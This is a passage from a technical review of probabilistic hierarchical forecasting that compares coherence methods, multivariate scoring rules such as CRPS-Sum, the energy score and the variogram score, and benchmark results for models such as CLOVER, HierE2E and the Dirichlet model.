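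The method suits very large hierarchies of sparse counts, including hierarchies that cross. It can't handle fractional sales, so Zambon and colleagues removed most of the items that Favorita sells by weight. It also assumes that the split between products changes only slowly. If a shop promotes one brand of umbrellas next week, e2eTD may raise the forecast for the whole department, but it won't give that brand a larger share.

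The forecast for a single product's total sales across all ten stores is probably too narrow, even if the forecasts for stores and departments are well calibrated. The program splits each store's departments separately, so a product that takes a large share in one store is no more likely to do so in another. But when a product suddenly becomes popular everywhere, its real shares rise together.

The table compares the four models on some practical points.

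| | CLOVER | Poisson mixture | Dirichlet model | e2eTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number samples for the bottom series | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Realistic chance of zero sales | Yes, from clipping | Yes | No | Yes |
| Crossing hierarchies | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other series whose past affects a bottom forecast | All in the hierarchy | Its aggregates | Its relatives in the tree | Upper-level series only |
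| Splits or shocks that persist from day to day | No | Yes | No | No |

### Penalizing gaps without forbidding them

Soft coherence allows forecasts to miss the constraint slightly. *When Rigidity Hurts* (Kamarthi, Kong and colleagues, 2023) proposed PROFHiT, a model of this kind. It forecasts a Gaussian for every series, aggregates included, and then adjusts each mean using the means of all the others. A learned weight determines how much of its original forecast each series keeps.

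The training loss is the usual measure of fit plus a penalty for each parent whose distribution differs from that of the sum of its children. If the parent has mean $\mu_p$ and variance $v_p$, and the sum of the children has mean $\mu_s$ and variance $v_s$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{v_p + (\mu_p-\mu_s)^2}{2v_s} + \frac{v_s + (\mu_p-\mu_s)^2}{2v_p} - 1\right].$$

The penalty is zero only if the parent's mean and variance both match those of the sum of its children. A parent with mean 100 and variance 100, whose children add up to a mean of 105 and a variance of 72, has a penalty of 0.18. If only the variances differed, it would be 0.03. The user sets a weight that determines how much these penalties count relative to accuracy.

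PROFHiT's formula for $v_s$ is flawed because it adds the children's variances as if the children were independent. For the earlier pair of shops, with standard deviations of 10 and a correlation of 0.8, it gives the total a variance of 200 instead of 360. A correct forecast would get a penalty of 0.09, while one that gave the total a variance of 200 would get none. The penalty therefore makes the forecast for the total too narrow, or the forecasts for the shops too wide, when the shops move together.

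PROFHiT also gives each series a separate Gaussian, with no joint distribution to sample from. In *CoRe*, Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025) object that independent draws from these Gaussians won't add up even if the penalty is zero. When they increased the penalty on tourism data, the gaps shrank but the CRPS doubled from 0.031 to 0.062. They attribute this to the penalty narrowing each series' distribution.

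#### A penalty on the weights

CoRe puts the penalty on the network itself. Most forecasting networks end with a linear layer, $\hat y = Wz + b$, where z is the output of the layer before it. Let H be the N by N matrix that replaces every forecast with the sum of its bottom-level forecasts. The gap is then

$$\hat y - H\hat y = (W - HW)z + (b - Hb),$$

and CoRe penalizes the size of W − HW and b − Hb.

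For example, suppose z has two entries, and the weights are (1, 2) for one part, (2, −1) for the other and (3.1, 1) for the total. The parts' weights add up to (3, 1), so if the biases also add up, the gap is 0.1 times the first entry of z. Training with the penalty would push the 3.1 toward 3. If the penalty reaches zero, the network's forecasts add up for every input, because its last layer then computes each total as the sum of its parts, which makes it a bottom-up model.

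PROFHiT's penalty depends on the outputs for the training data, so it gives no guarantee for new inputs. Cristian and colleagues prove that CoRe's gaps stay small with high probability. The proof relies on batch normalization, a step that keeps the entries of z on a standard scale. This scale comes from the training data, so an unusual input that makes z much larger also makes the gap larger, unless the penalty is exactly zero. In their tests on road traffic, CoRe's average gap was 0.007, compared with 0.034 for PROFHiT and 0.037 for the same network without a penalty.

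CoRe also works with models that generate joint samples by adding noise inside the network. Every sample passes through the same last layer, so each one nearly adds up. CoRe can't be used with a model that outputs only a mean and variance for each series, because its samples are drawn outside the network.

### Strict or soft coherence

The main argument for soft coherence is that recorded data don't always add up. Kamarthi and colleagues use records of flu-like illness for US states, regions and the whole country, and Facebook surveys of Covid-19 symptoms. Agencies or surveys measure these values separately at different levels, so reporting errors, delays and revisions can keep the lower levels from summing to the higher ones. A model that forces its forecasts to add up can't match such data exactly at every level. Cristian and colleagues add that a strict constraint can make training harder,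 because the network may settle on a solution that adds up but isn't very accurate.

The evidence is weaker for business data. Kamarthi and colleagues' other three datasets, on tourism, employment and Wikipedia, contain no gaps because their totals were calculated from the bottom series. A retailer's sales totals usually come from the same records as its shop-level figures. Cristian and colleagues had to create gaps in their test data by deleting a random 20% of the bottom series and keeping the original totals.

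A simpler remedy for this kind of gap is to add another bottom series. If some shops are missing from the records, a forecaster can add a series called "other", equal to the total minus the recorded shops. The data then add up again, so a strict model applies. This also works for measurement errors, but the extra series may be negative, which rules out clipping at zero, Poisson counts and Dirichlet shares.

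Zambon and colleagues make the case for strict coherence in planning. A retailer decides how much of each product to reorder for each store, how much capacity each store needs, and its strategy for a category or a country. Coherent forecasts ensure that these decisions are all based on the same view of demand. If a regional depot plans for 1,000 units while its shops expect a total of 1,030, someone has to decide which number is right. The forecasts can also disagree about risk. The depot's own forecast might put the chance of demand above 1,200 at 2% while the shops' joint forecast implies 8%, which would justify different safety stocks.

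A planner could use a soft model and then project its forecasts so that they add up exactly, but projecting after training made forecasts less accurate in Utkarsh and colleagues' tests. Strict coherence therefore seems the better default where totals are calculated from the parts. Soft coherence makes more sense for predicting figures that different agencies will publish separately. Even in epidemics, though, the true case counts add up, so a hospital system allocating beds may prefer a strict forecast of the true counts, with a separate allowance for reporting errors.

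## The dispute over how joint forecasts are scored, 2022 to 2026

Most published comparisons of GP-Copula and its successors rank the models by CRPS-Sum. *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a forecast that is badly wrong for the individual series can still beat GP-Copula on this score. The main alternative scores miss other kinds of error and need far more test data than most comparisons use.

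### What CRPS and CRPS-Sum leave out

The average CRPS can't distinguish two joint forecasts with the same marginal distributions. Their scores match on every test date, so more data won't separate them. The true joint distribution still gets the best possible score on average, but so does every other forecast with the right marginals.

CRPS-Sum scores only the forecast distribution of the total. Suppose two shops sell 90 and 10 units, and a model predicts 10 and 90 with certainty. The actual and predicted totals are both 100, so the CRPS-Sum is zero, a perfect score, although the forecast for each shop is off by 80. A forecast of (50, 50) or (0, 100) would also score zero.

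Errors in the covariance can cancel in the same way. For the 370 electricity customers, a Gaussian forecast's CRPS-Sum depends on the 68,635 distinct entries of Σ only through the variance of the total. If a model overestimates one pair's covariance by 20 and underestimates another pair's by 20, its CRPS-Sum doesn't change.

Koochali and colleagues also simulated pairs of Gaussian series and found that CRPS-Sum is very sensitive to a wrong correlation when the true one is negative, but hardly sensitive when it is positive. In the earlier example with two standard deviations of 10, treating the series as independent raises the expected CRPS-Sum by 1.8% if the true correlation is 0.8 and by 23% if it is −0.8. Koochali and colleagues consider this asymmetry a bias. But the mistake is worse for the total in the second case, where the total's forecast standard deviation is more than twice the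 true one, than in the first, where it is 25% too low. The asymmetry is a flaw only if CRPS-Sum is meant to measure dependence in general.

### Two simple forecasts that beat GP-Copula

Koochali and colleagues ran their main test on the eight exchange rates from the 2019 comparison, with the same evaluation settings. They compared GP-Copula with two models that require no training. The first averages the latest values of all eight currencies and predicts that average for each one. With two currencies at 0.6 and 1.4, it would predict 1.0 for both. The second predicts that each currency will stay at its latest value. Both add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.0001.

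| Score (lower is better) | GP-Copula | Same value for all currencies | Each currency's latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS-Sum | 0.0070 | 0.0049 | 0.0048 |
| Average CRPS | 0.0092 | 0.4425 | 0.0077 |
| Energy score | 0.0043 | 0.2037 | 0.0032 |

The model that predicts the same value for all eight currencies has an average CRPS 48 times GP-Copula's, but its CRPS-Sum is 30% lower. As with the (50, 50) forecast in the example above, predicting the average for every series leaves the sum unchanged, so the model forecasts the total as well as if it had predicted each currency separately.

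The other result is less damaging to CRPS-Sum than it looks. The latest-value forecast beats GP-Copula on all three scores, so CRPS-Sum ranks the two the same way the energy score does. Calling this forecast "random noise" is also misleading, since it is a standard baseline for exchange rates, whose daily changes are very hard to predict. Its CRPS-Sum of 0.0048 is close to the 0.005 to 0.006 that the normalizing flows and TimeGrad reached on the same dataset. The exchange-rate dataset is therefore a poor test of whether a complicated model has learned anything.

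The study covers only one real dataset. On hourly solar or traffic data, repeating the latest value for 24 hours would miss the daily cycle, and the total across series would be wrong too. Koochali and colleagues advise checking the average CRPS before CRPS-Sum, a step that would have exposed the same-value model immediately. They point out that some papers, including the one on TimeGrad, don't report the average CRPS.

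### The energy score and the variogram score

The energy score compares whole vectors, so the swapped forecast for the two shops would score 113 instead of zero. It is also strictly proper, meaning that with enough data, only the true joint distribution gets the best average score. But a wrong dependence structure often changes the score very little, because the distance between two long vectors depends mostly on the errors in the individual values.

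Meteorologists developed the variogram score to measure dependence more directly. It compares the observed difference between two series with the difference that the forecast expects:

$$\text{VS}_p(F, y) = \sum_{i<j} \Big( |y_i - y_j|^{p} - E|Y_i - Y_j|^{p} \Big)^2 .$$

The sum runs over all pairs of series, Y is a draw from the forecast, and p is often 0.5. If two series usually rise and fall together, the difference between them stays fairly small, but a forecast in which they are independent will predict larger differences.

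The table applies the four scores to some small examples. In the last three rows, the forecast gives equal chances to two outcomes.

| Forecast | Outcome | Average CRPS | CRPS-Sum | Energy score | Variogram score (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 90) | (90, 10) | 80 | 0 | 113 | 0 |
| (8, 8) or (12, 12) | (12, 12) | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| (8, 12) or (12, 8) | (12, 12) | 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 4 |
| (108, 108) or (112, 112) | (12, 12) | 97 | 194 | 137 | 0 |

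The variogram score clearly penalizes the wrong link in the third row. But it gives a perfect result in the last row, where every value is about 100 too high, because adding the same amount to all series leaves their differences unchanged. It also doesn't penalize the swapped shops in the first row, since |10 − 90| equals |90 − 10|. The variogram score is therefore useful only alongside a score that measures the individual forecasts.

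The variogram score's ability to separate competing models also depends on p. In *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) calculated an index of how clearly each score separates models. The index averaged 1.23 for the energy score. For the variogram score, it averaged 2.79 with p = 0.5, 5.30 with p = 1 and 78.13 with p = 2. However, the variogram score with p = 2 sometimes ranked the models wrongly, because a few very large terms can dominate its sum.

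Another approach is to score the dependence separately. In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019), Ziel and Berk combined the CRPS of the marginals with an energy score for the copula. The combined score reacted much more strongly to a wrong correlation than the plain energy score, but they caution that this doesn't necessarily make it better at distinguishing forecasts. A score that changes a lot between two models can also vary a lot from one test date to the next.

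### How much data each score needs

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured how often a score detects a known error. They took an artificial distribution, created a forecast that differed from it by one specific flaw, and tested whether the forecast scored significantly worse than the true distribution on 30 outcomes. They set the threshold so that a score with no information would raise a false alarm 5% of the time, and sized each flaw so that the log score would detect it 80% of the time. The log score is the best possible detector, but it requires the forecast's exact density.

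They ran 19 such tests with 16 to 4,096 variables and up to 16,384 forecast samples. The table gives some of the detection rates, taken at the best number of samples in each case and averaged over the numbers of variables. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is roughly a Gaussian log score, computed from the mean and covariance of the samples.

| Flaw in the forecast | Average CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani |
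|---|---|---|---|---|
| All means wrong | 77% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| Misses equal positive correlations | 8% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Misses correlations of alternating sign | 8% | 27% | 28% | 52% |
| Misses correlations within separate pairs | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| One peak instead of two | 9% | 10% | 8% | 7% |

No score computed from samples came close to the log score at detecting errors in the dependence between variables. The energy score detected missing positive correlations half of the time only with 16 variables and at least 8,192 forecast samples. With more than 64 variables, its detection rate stayed below about 20%. The variogram score was less sensitive to the number of samples, but both scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the log score. The Dawid–Sebastiani score did better partly because the test data were Gaussian, and it can't be computed unless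 there are more samples than variables.

These flaws are small when there are many variables. The missing correlation is 0.21 for 16 variables, 0.036 for 128 and 0.0012 for 4,096. With 16 variables and larger correlations, every score except the average CRPS eventually detected the flaw every time. But a small correlation can still matter, since even in the 16-variable case, leaving it out halves the standard deviation of the total.

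Marcotte and colleagues didn't test CRPS-Sum, but its detection rate on their Gaussian examples can be calculated directly, assuming plenty of forecast samples. If all the missing correlations are positive, CRPS-Sum would detect the flaw about 60% of the time with 16 series and 75% with 128, better than the energy or variogram score. If they alternate in sign, the rates fall to about 10% and 6%, because the correlations almost cancel in the total. CRPS-Sum is therefore good at testing whether a forecast captures a shared movement of all the series, but close to useless for detecting errors that leave the total unchanged.

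In a more realistic test, Marcotte and colleagues trained TACTiS on data from 137 solar plants, treated its 12-hour forecasts as the truth, and shuffled the samples to remove all dependence. Shuffling reduced profit by 2.3% in a model of an operator who chooses which plants to run and how much electricity to promise. The average CRPS detected the shuffling 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate, while the energy and variogram scores detected it almost always. On electricity data, the detection rates were 35% for the energy score and 71% for the variogram score, and on air pollution data they were 34% and 30%. These figures are somewhat too high because the test used the same samples as both outcomes and forecasts.

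### What this means for the published rankings

The standard datasets are much harder than most of these tests. A 24-hour forecast for the road sensors has 963 × 24 = 23,112 values, and papers usually evaluate it on seven test windows with 100 to 1,000 samples. The electricity data contain 5,790 hours, but only seven windows are used for testing. Marcotte and colleagues conclude that the scores they examined are generally unreliable under these conditions.

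CRPS-Sum avoids the problem of dimension because it reduces each hour to one number, but it still depends on the few test windows. Salinas and colleagues reported the variation over three training runs, all evaluated on the same windows. A small spread between runs means retraining wouldn't change the result much, but the result could still differ for another week of traffic. A difference such as 0.021 against 0.024 on Electricity could easily depend on which seven days the test covers.

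The rankings are still evidence about forecasts of the total, but they don't show which model has the best joint distribution, or even the best forecasts for single series. GP-Copula often beat the transformer with a flow on single series.

One argument for CRPS-Sum is that planners often need the total. A grid operator has to match total demand, and a warehouse has to store all its products at once. *Teger* (2026), which presents a traffic forecasting model, justifies the score by noting that the variance of a sum depends on the covariances of its parts, so wrong correlations lead to a badly calibrated total. This holds unless the errors cancel. In electricity or traffic data, many of the correlations are probably positive because most series share a daily rhythm and the same weather.

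Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested this defense directly in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*. They took marginal forecasts from three pretrained models on 14 tasks and rearranged the same samples in different ways, so that only the dependence changed. With 100 samples, adding between-series correlations estimated from past data improved the CRPS of the overall mean by 2.5% and the variogram score for pairs of series by 4.7%, but the energy score by only 0.02%.

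They then replaced the estimated correlations with wrong ones. One version gave every pair the average correlation, and another assigned the estimated correlations to randomly chosen series. The variogram score was better with the correct correlations on 12 of the 14 datasets in both comparisons. The CRPS of the overall mean was the same to three decimals, as expected, because both replacements keep the sum of all the correlations the same. So a score based on the total can show that a model has captured some shared movement, but not that it has linked the right series.

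### Scoring every level of a hierarchy

Scoring a hierarchical forecast checks many sums at once. With the scaled CRPS computed at every level, the swapped forecast for the two shops would score poorly because each shop is scored as well as the total. The variances at different levels also determine some covariances. If two shops each have a variance of 100 and their total has a variance of 360, their covariance must be (360 − 100 − 100)/2 = 80.

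With more shops, the totals no longer determine every covariance. Covariances that cancel in every total go undetected, as in the earlier example with umbrellas, raincoats and sunglasses. The larger tourism dataset has 251 aggregates for 46,056 pairs of bottom series, and the road traffic hierarchy has 7 aggregates for 19,900 pairs. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all weighted sums of a set of variables determine their joint distribution, but a hierarchy includes only a few of those sums.

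This defense also requires the forecast for the total to be the sum of the samples for its parts. An ordinary DeepVAR forecasts the total as a separate series, so it could score well at every level while treating the shops as independent. To test how well it models dependence between the shops, an evaluator would have to ignore its forecasts for the totals and add up its samples for the shops.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general approach that includes hierarchical scoring. An evaluator applies the same transformation, such as a regional sum, to the forecast and the outcome, then applies an ordinary proper score to the result. Pic and colleagues recommend using several such scores, each aimed at one feature of the forecast. For sales data, an evaluator could also score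 the difference in sales between two competing products, which no hierarchy includes.

### Benchmarks and new scores in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have changed their measures. *From Samples to Scenarios* (2025) cites Marcotte and colleagues' findings as a reason to supplement the CRPS of each series with "distortion", the error of whichever forecast scenario comes closest to the outcome across all series. Distortion does depend on the joint forecast, but it ignores the probability the model assigned to that scenario. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) recommends the energy and variogram scores for decisions that depend on a whole path, for example on when a value will cross a threshold.

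Li and colleagues evaluated FaCoDiff in November 2026 with the CRPS, the energy score and the variogram score, among others. FaCoDiff had the lowest average variogram score on eight of their nine datasets. When they shuffled its samples to break the links between series, the joint scores got worse on Solar and Weather. The shuffling could not have changed the average CRPS, because the CRPS scores each series separately.

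Yao, Zhang and colleagues introduced fps-bench, the broadest new benchmark, in *PathFM* in October 2026. One of its developers, Michael Bohlke-Schneider, also co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced CRPS-Sum. The benchmark covers 94 forecasting tasks and uses six scores: the energy score, a version of the energy score for changes between time steps, the variogram score, and the CRPS of the total, the maximum and the time at which a series first crosses a threshold. But it mostly measures dependence over time, and its variogram score compares different time steps instead of different series. Yao and colleagues note that three established benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, still score only marginal forecasts, even on multivariate tasks.

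In *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting*, Redhead, Lee and colleagues (2026) proposed scores that compare the shapes of whole sample paths and emphasize rare or costly outcomes. In a simulation, a forecast that ignored the dependence between series scored 26% worse than the true distribution on one of the new measures, 7% worse on the variogram score, 2% worse on the energy score and 0% worse on the CRPS. However, the new measure varied by about 20% between runs, so a single comparison could easily miss the difference.

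They also checked which scores identify the most useful model for a given decision. For planning the capacity of a computing system, the variogram score identified the best model in all 20 trials. For dividing money between currencies, the variogram score, the CRPS and the energy score never identified it, while a version of the new score built around the investor's objective did so in 16 of 20 trials. If the decision is known in advance, it may therefore be better to score the forecast directly on that decision, as CRPS-Sum does for someone who only needs the total.

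## How DeepVAR-based and coherent models compare, 2021 to 2026

CLOVER has the lowest scaled CRPS on five of the six datasets in its developers' comparison of coherent models. HierE2E, the coherent version of DeepVAR, is competitive on small datasets but does worse than classical methods on retail sales. These rankings provide little evidence about the value of coherence or of a learned covariance, because the models also differ in their networks, inputs and training losses.

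### The shared datasets

Most of the papers use the same datasets, though not always with the same dates or forecast lengths. The table lists the versions that Négiar and colleagues used for CLOVER.

| Dataset | Contents | Series (bottom series) | History | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Australian employment | 57 (32) | 503 months | 12 months |
| Traffic | Use of freeway lanes near San Francisco | 207 (200) | 366 days | 1 day |
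| Tourism | Visits within Australia | 89 (56) | 36 quarters | 4 quarters |
| Tourism-L | Visits within Australia, in more detail | 555 (304) | 228 months | 12 months |
| Wiki | Wikipedia page views | 199 (150) | 366 days | 7 days |
| Favorita | Grocery sales in Ecuador | 371,312 (217,944) | 1,688 days | 34 days |

Each model was tested only on the last stretch of data, so every score depends on a single period. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores at each level, so in Tourism-L the national total counts as much as all 304 bottom-level series together.

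Traffic is the extreme case because its forecast covers only one day, so the score for the total depends on a single data point. The halves and quarters add six more, and these seven points determine three of the four levels in the average. Luck can therefore matter a lot. In tests by Olivares and colleagues, a simple Poisson regression was the best of six methods for the total, scoring 0.0063 against 0.0183 for HierE2E, but the worst for single lanes.

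The test day is also unusual. *Dirichlet Proportions Model for Hierarchically Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting* identifies it as December 31, and the data cover only one year, so no model could have learned from an earlier New Year's Eve. The lanes are grouped at random, so the hierarchy has no connection to the roads.

### CLOVER and its rivals

The table gives the overall scaled CRPS from Négiar and colleagues (lower is better). ARIMA is a classical model that forecasts each series from its own past values and errors. The reconciled version combines Ben Taieb and colleagues' 2017 algorithm with MinT, and the bottom-up version adds up samples for the bottom series.

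| Dataset | CLOVER | HierE2E | Poisson mixture | ARIMA, reconciled | ARIMA, bottom-up | ARIMA, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.0074 | 0.0171 | 0.0102 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 0.0070 |
| Traffic | 0.0171 | 0.0375 | 0.0907 | 0.0677 | 0.0736 | 0.0751 |
| Tourism | 0.0631 | 0.0761 | 0.0740 | 0.0812 | 0.0703 | 0.0759 |
| Tourism-L | 0.1197 | 0.1472 | 0.1249 | – | 0.1375 | 0.1416 |
| Wiki | 0.2475 | 0.2592 | 0.3158 | 0.4008 | 0.2816 | 0.3907 |
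| Favorita | 0.2908 | 0.5298 | 0.4020 | 0.4670 | 0.4110 | 0.4373 |

CLOVER's error is 54% lower than the next best model's on Traffic and 28% lower on Favorita. It is 10% lower on Tourism and 4% to 5% lower on Tourism-L and Wiki, but on Labour it is 10% higher than reconciled ARIMA's. The average gain of 15% that Négiar and colleagues report therefore comes mostly from two datasets, and the median gain is about 7%. On Tourism-L, the 95% intervals of CLOVER and the Poisson mixture overlap, and they cover only the variation between training runs.

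Négiar and colleagues suggest that Labour's 57 monthly series may be too few to train a neural network well. They also mention that shared trends can create false relationships between series. This can't explain CLOVER's score, because CLOVER ran on Labour without its cross-series layer, but it might have affected HierE2E, whose network always takes in every series.

On Favorita, HierE2E scores worse than incoherent ARIMA at every level, by 5% for single stores and 51% for national sales. On most of the datasets, it is weakest at the top of the hierarchy. On Tourism-L, its score is within 1% of CLOVER's for the 304 bottom series, but for the national total it is 0.0842, compared with 0.0292 for CLOVER and 0.0263 for incoherent ARIMA. Either a poor covariance or a poor mean forecast for the total could produce this pattern. Négiar and colleagues compared the mean forecasts of several models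 but did not include HierE2E, so the cause remains unclear.

### Where CLOVER's lead comes from

Négiar and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that change one part of a model at a time. Both used validation data from the Traffic dataset, with five training runs for each version.

| Version | Scaled CRPS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| CLOVER | 0.0242 | ±0.0035 |
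| CLOVER without its cross-series layer | 0.0613 | ±0.0257 |
| *Second experiment* | | |
| CLOVER, trained on the CRPS | 0.0259 | ±0.0060 |
| CLOVER, trained on the energy score | 0.0269 | ±0.0044 |
| CLOVER, trained on the likelihood | 0.0879 | ±0.1136 |
| Incoherent Gaussian output | 0.0734 | ±0.0253 |
| Incoherent Student-t output | 0.0600 | ±0.0367 |

The reported gains are 66% from the cross-series layer and nearly 60% from CRPS training, but the averages in the tables are 61% and 71%. The 71% figure is very uncertain, given the few failed runs.

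DeepVAR's shared state serves a similar purpose to the cross-series layer, which probably explains why CLOVER and HierE2E far outperform the other models on Traffic. Olivares and colleagues suggest instead that HierE2E did well because it had holiday inputs that competing models lacked. But CLOVER more than halved HierE2E's error on Traffic using inputs that included weekends but not holidays.

CLOVER also benefits from training on the same score that ranks the models. Négiar and colleagues trained a second version on the energy score, and its scaled CRPS was higher than the first version's on all six datasets, by 1% on Labour, 6% on both tourism datasets, 13% on Favorita, 29% on Wiki and 33% on Traffic. With this loss, CLOVER would have lost two of its five wins, coming behind the Poisson mixture on Tourism-L and behind HierE2E on Wiki.

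A covariance changes the spread of a total but not its mean, apart from small effects of clipping at zero. On Traffic, CLOVER's squared error for the mean, relative to a forecast that repeats the last value, is 0.0008, compared with 0.0199 for the best ARIMA method and 0.1750 for the Poisson mixture. So a large part of CLOVER's lead on this dataset must come from more accurate mean forecasts, not from the covariance.

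The results differ on Tourism, where bottom-up ARIMA has a slightly lower squared error than CLOVER (0.0994 against 0.1078) but an 11% higher CRPS. CLOVER's lower CRPS seems to come from the spread of its forecasts, although the gap in squared error is well within the variation between runs.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of coherence or of the covariance. The incoherent outputs in the second ablation were trained on the likelihood, so they should be compared with the likelihood-trained CLOVER. Its average is worse than both of theirs, but the intervals are too wide to support a conclusion. Négiar and colleagues also didn't test CLOVER without its shared factors. Their plots show that many of the learned correlations are close to zero, but the factors could still matter, since even weak correlations can greatly widen the distribution of a total.

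### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test would use one network with several different output stages. Every version would receive the past values of all the series, along with the same calendar and holiday inputs. The training loss would have to be the CRPS or the energy score, because a projected forecast has no ordinary likelihood. The tuning budget should be equal too, and the test should cover many starting dates. Three comparisons would then separate the effects:

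| One version | The other version | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts for all series | The same forecasts, projected during training | Coherence by projection |
| Bottom series with independent noise, summed | Bottom series with shared factors, summed | The covariance |
| All series with independent noise, projected | Bottom series with independent noise, summed | The method of making forecasts add up |

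Such a test is practical. Négiar and colleagues list 28 networks in an open-source library, including DeepAR, that can use CLOVER's output stage.

The 2025 tests by Utkarsh and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of coherence on accuracy. A network trained through an oblique projection scored better than plain DeepVAR on three datasets and worse on two, which is weak evidence that coherence by itself improves accuracy.

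For dependence, Olivares and colleagues scored the Poisson mixture with and without its training groups.

| Dataset | Trained on groups | Trained on single series |
|---|---|---|
| Tourism-L, overall | 0.1249 | 0.1274 |
| Tourism-L, national total | 0.0431 | 0.0514 |
| Tourism-L, bottom series | 0.2629 | 0.2481 |
| Favorita, overall | 0.4020 | 0.5301 |
| Traffic, overall | 0.0907 | 0.0704 |

On Tourism-L, grouping improves the total and slightly harms the bottom series, as one would expect if the model gives up some accuracy on single series to learn dependence. On Traffic, where the groups are random, it makes the overall forecast worse. (Négiar and colleagues' comparison includes only the grouped version, which understates how well the Poisson mixture can do on Traffic.)

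Grouping changed the accuracy of individual forecasts as well as the modeled dependence between series. On Tourism-L, the squared error of the mean forecast for the national total was 0.0597 with groups and 0.3371 without. On Favorita, forecasts for single stores improved by 18%. Modeling how stores move together can't directly improve the forecast for one store, so the grouped training must have helped the network in some other way.

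Zambon and colleagues made a narrower change, replacing the copula in e2eTD with independent splits and keeping everything else, including the dependence that the bottom series inherit from the forecasts above them. The average error rose by 4.7% on Favorita and fell by 0.6% on the Walmart data. Removing inputs such as holidays and the payment dates of food benefits raised the Walmart error by 18.3%, so a difference in inputs between two models could easily hide the effect of a covariance.

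### How stable the numbers are

Small changes in the evaluation, such as a finer grid of quantile levels for estimating the CRPS, can move a score as much as a new model does. The 2021 evaluation of HierE2E used steps of 5%, while Olivares and colleagues and Négiar and colleagues used steps of 1%. The coarse grid leaves out the far tails, where the quantile loss is small, so its average is higher. For a well-calibrated Gaussian forecast, moving from 19 levels to 99 lowers the score by nearly 4%. HierE2E's published score on Tourism-L fell by 3%, from 0.1520 to 0.1472, which the finer grid is enough to explain.

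CLOVER's lead over the next best model on Tourism-L or Wiki is about the same size, so scores from different papers can't be safely mixed. Even so, CLOVER's comparison omits a notable model, Wang and colleagues' 2022 transformer with a flow. It scored 0.1135 on Tourism-L, 5% below CLOVER's 0.1197. That score apparently used the coarser grid, and the finer grid would probably widen the difference. CLOVER does better on Traffic, with 0.0171 against 0.0217.

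Forecast lengths differ as well. Négiar and colleagues reran HierE2E on Tourism with a four-quarter forecast, although its 2021 settings used eight quarters. Their paper gives CLOVER's test period for Labour as 12 months in one place and 8 in another.

Results on Labour are the least comparable across papers. Reconciled ARIMA scores 0.0067 in the CLOVER paper and 0.0393 in the Google paper on the Dirichlet model. HierE2E scores 0.0171 and 0.0340, so it does much worse than ARIMA in the CLOVER paper but better in the Google paper. Different test periods may explain this. The CLOVER data end in December 2019, while the Google paper uses 514 months of data. If its series start in February 1978, like CLOVER's, they run to November 2020, and the eight test months fall in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. ARIMA may therefore do better on Labour only in calm periods.

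The Poisson mixture's reported advantage shrank over time. An early abstract by Olivares and colleagues reported improvements of 17.1% on Tourism-L, 24.2% on Favorita and 6.9% on Traffic. The published version reported 11.8%, 8.1% and no improvement. The published percentages compare the mixture with incoherent ARIMA, which was the strongest alternative on Tourism-L and Favorita. When Négiar and colleagues added bottom-up ARIMA to the comparison, the mixture's lead fell again, to 9% on Tourism-L and 2% on Favorita, and the Favorita lead was smaller than the uncertainty from retraining.

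Agreement between papers can also be misleading. The Poisson mixture and CLOVER papers, which share several authors, report identical HierE2E scores and margins of error on Traffic, Tourism-L and Favorita. These figures should count as one measurement.

All the comparisons here come from developers of a competing model, who have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's. The Google results are probably the most useful check on HierE2E because they come from another company. In the 2025 rerun by Utkarsh and colleagues, HierE2E did worse than DeepVAR on four of five datasets. That rerun is less independent of the CLOVER work, since Négiar and colleagues thank Utkarsh for a suggestion about their training loss.

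### The Dirichlet model

The Google paper extended the Traffic and Wiki forecasts from one day to seven, partly so that the evaluation would not rely on New Year's Eve. It also added two retail datasets, Favorita and M5. M5 contains Walmart sales and comes from a forecasting competition. The table gives the scaled CRPS averaged over all levels. The last column shows the best result from four standard methods of making ARIMA forecasts add up.

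| Dataset | Series | Dirichlet model | HierE2E | Ben Taieb and colleagues' method | Best other ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 3,060 | 0.0970 | 0.1586 | 0.1257 | 0.1191 |
| Favorita | 4,471 | 0.1179 | above 0.1392 | 0.4541 | 0.1392 |
| Labour | 57 | 0.0250 | 0.0340 | 0.0393 | 0.0346 |
| Traffic | 207 | 0.0526 | 0.0506 | 0.1019 | 0.0757 |
| Wiki | 199 | 0.2706 | 0.2769 | 0.5033 | 0.3631 |
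| Tourism-L | 555 | 0.1407 | 0.1520 | 0.1474 or above | 0.1474 |

The Dirichlet model beats the best rival by 19% on M5 and 15% on Favorita. On Traffic it is level with HierE2E, which confirms that HierE2E's good performance there doesn't depend on a single day. The gain on Labour is 26%, but HierE2E's standard error of 0.0088 is about the same size as the gap. The 2% gain on Wiki is also within the noise.

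The Favorita scores are much better than CLOVER's 0.2908, but they are for a different task. In the Google version, each bottom-level series is one product's sales across all stores, which is much smoother than that product's sales in a single store.

HierE2E again does badly on retail sales, where simple ARIMA methods beat it on both datasets. On M5, its error score is three times the Dirichlet model's for total sales but only 16% higher for single products. The Google researchers suspect that thousands of series make DeepVAR's input layer too large and joint training too difficult.

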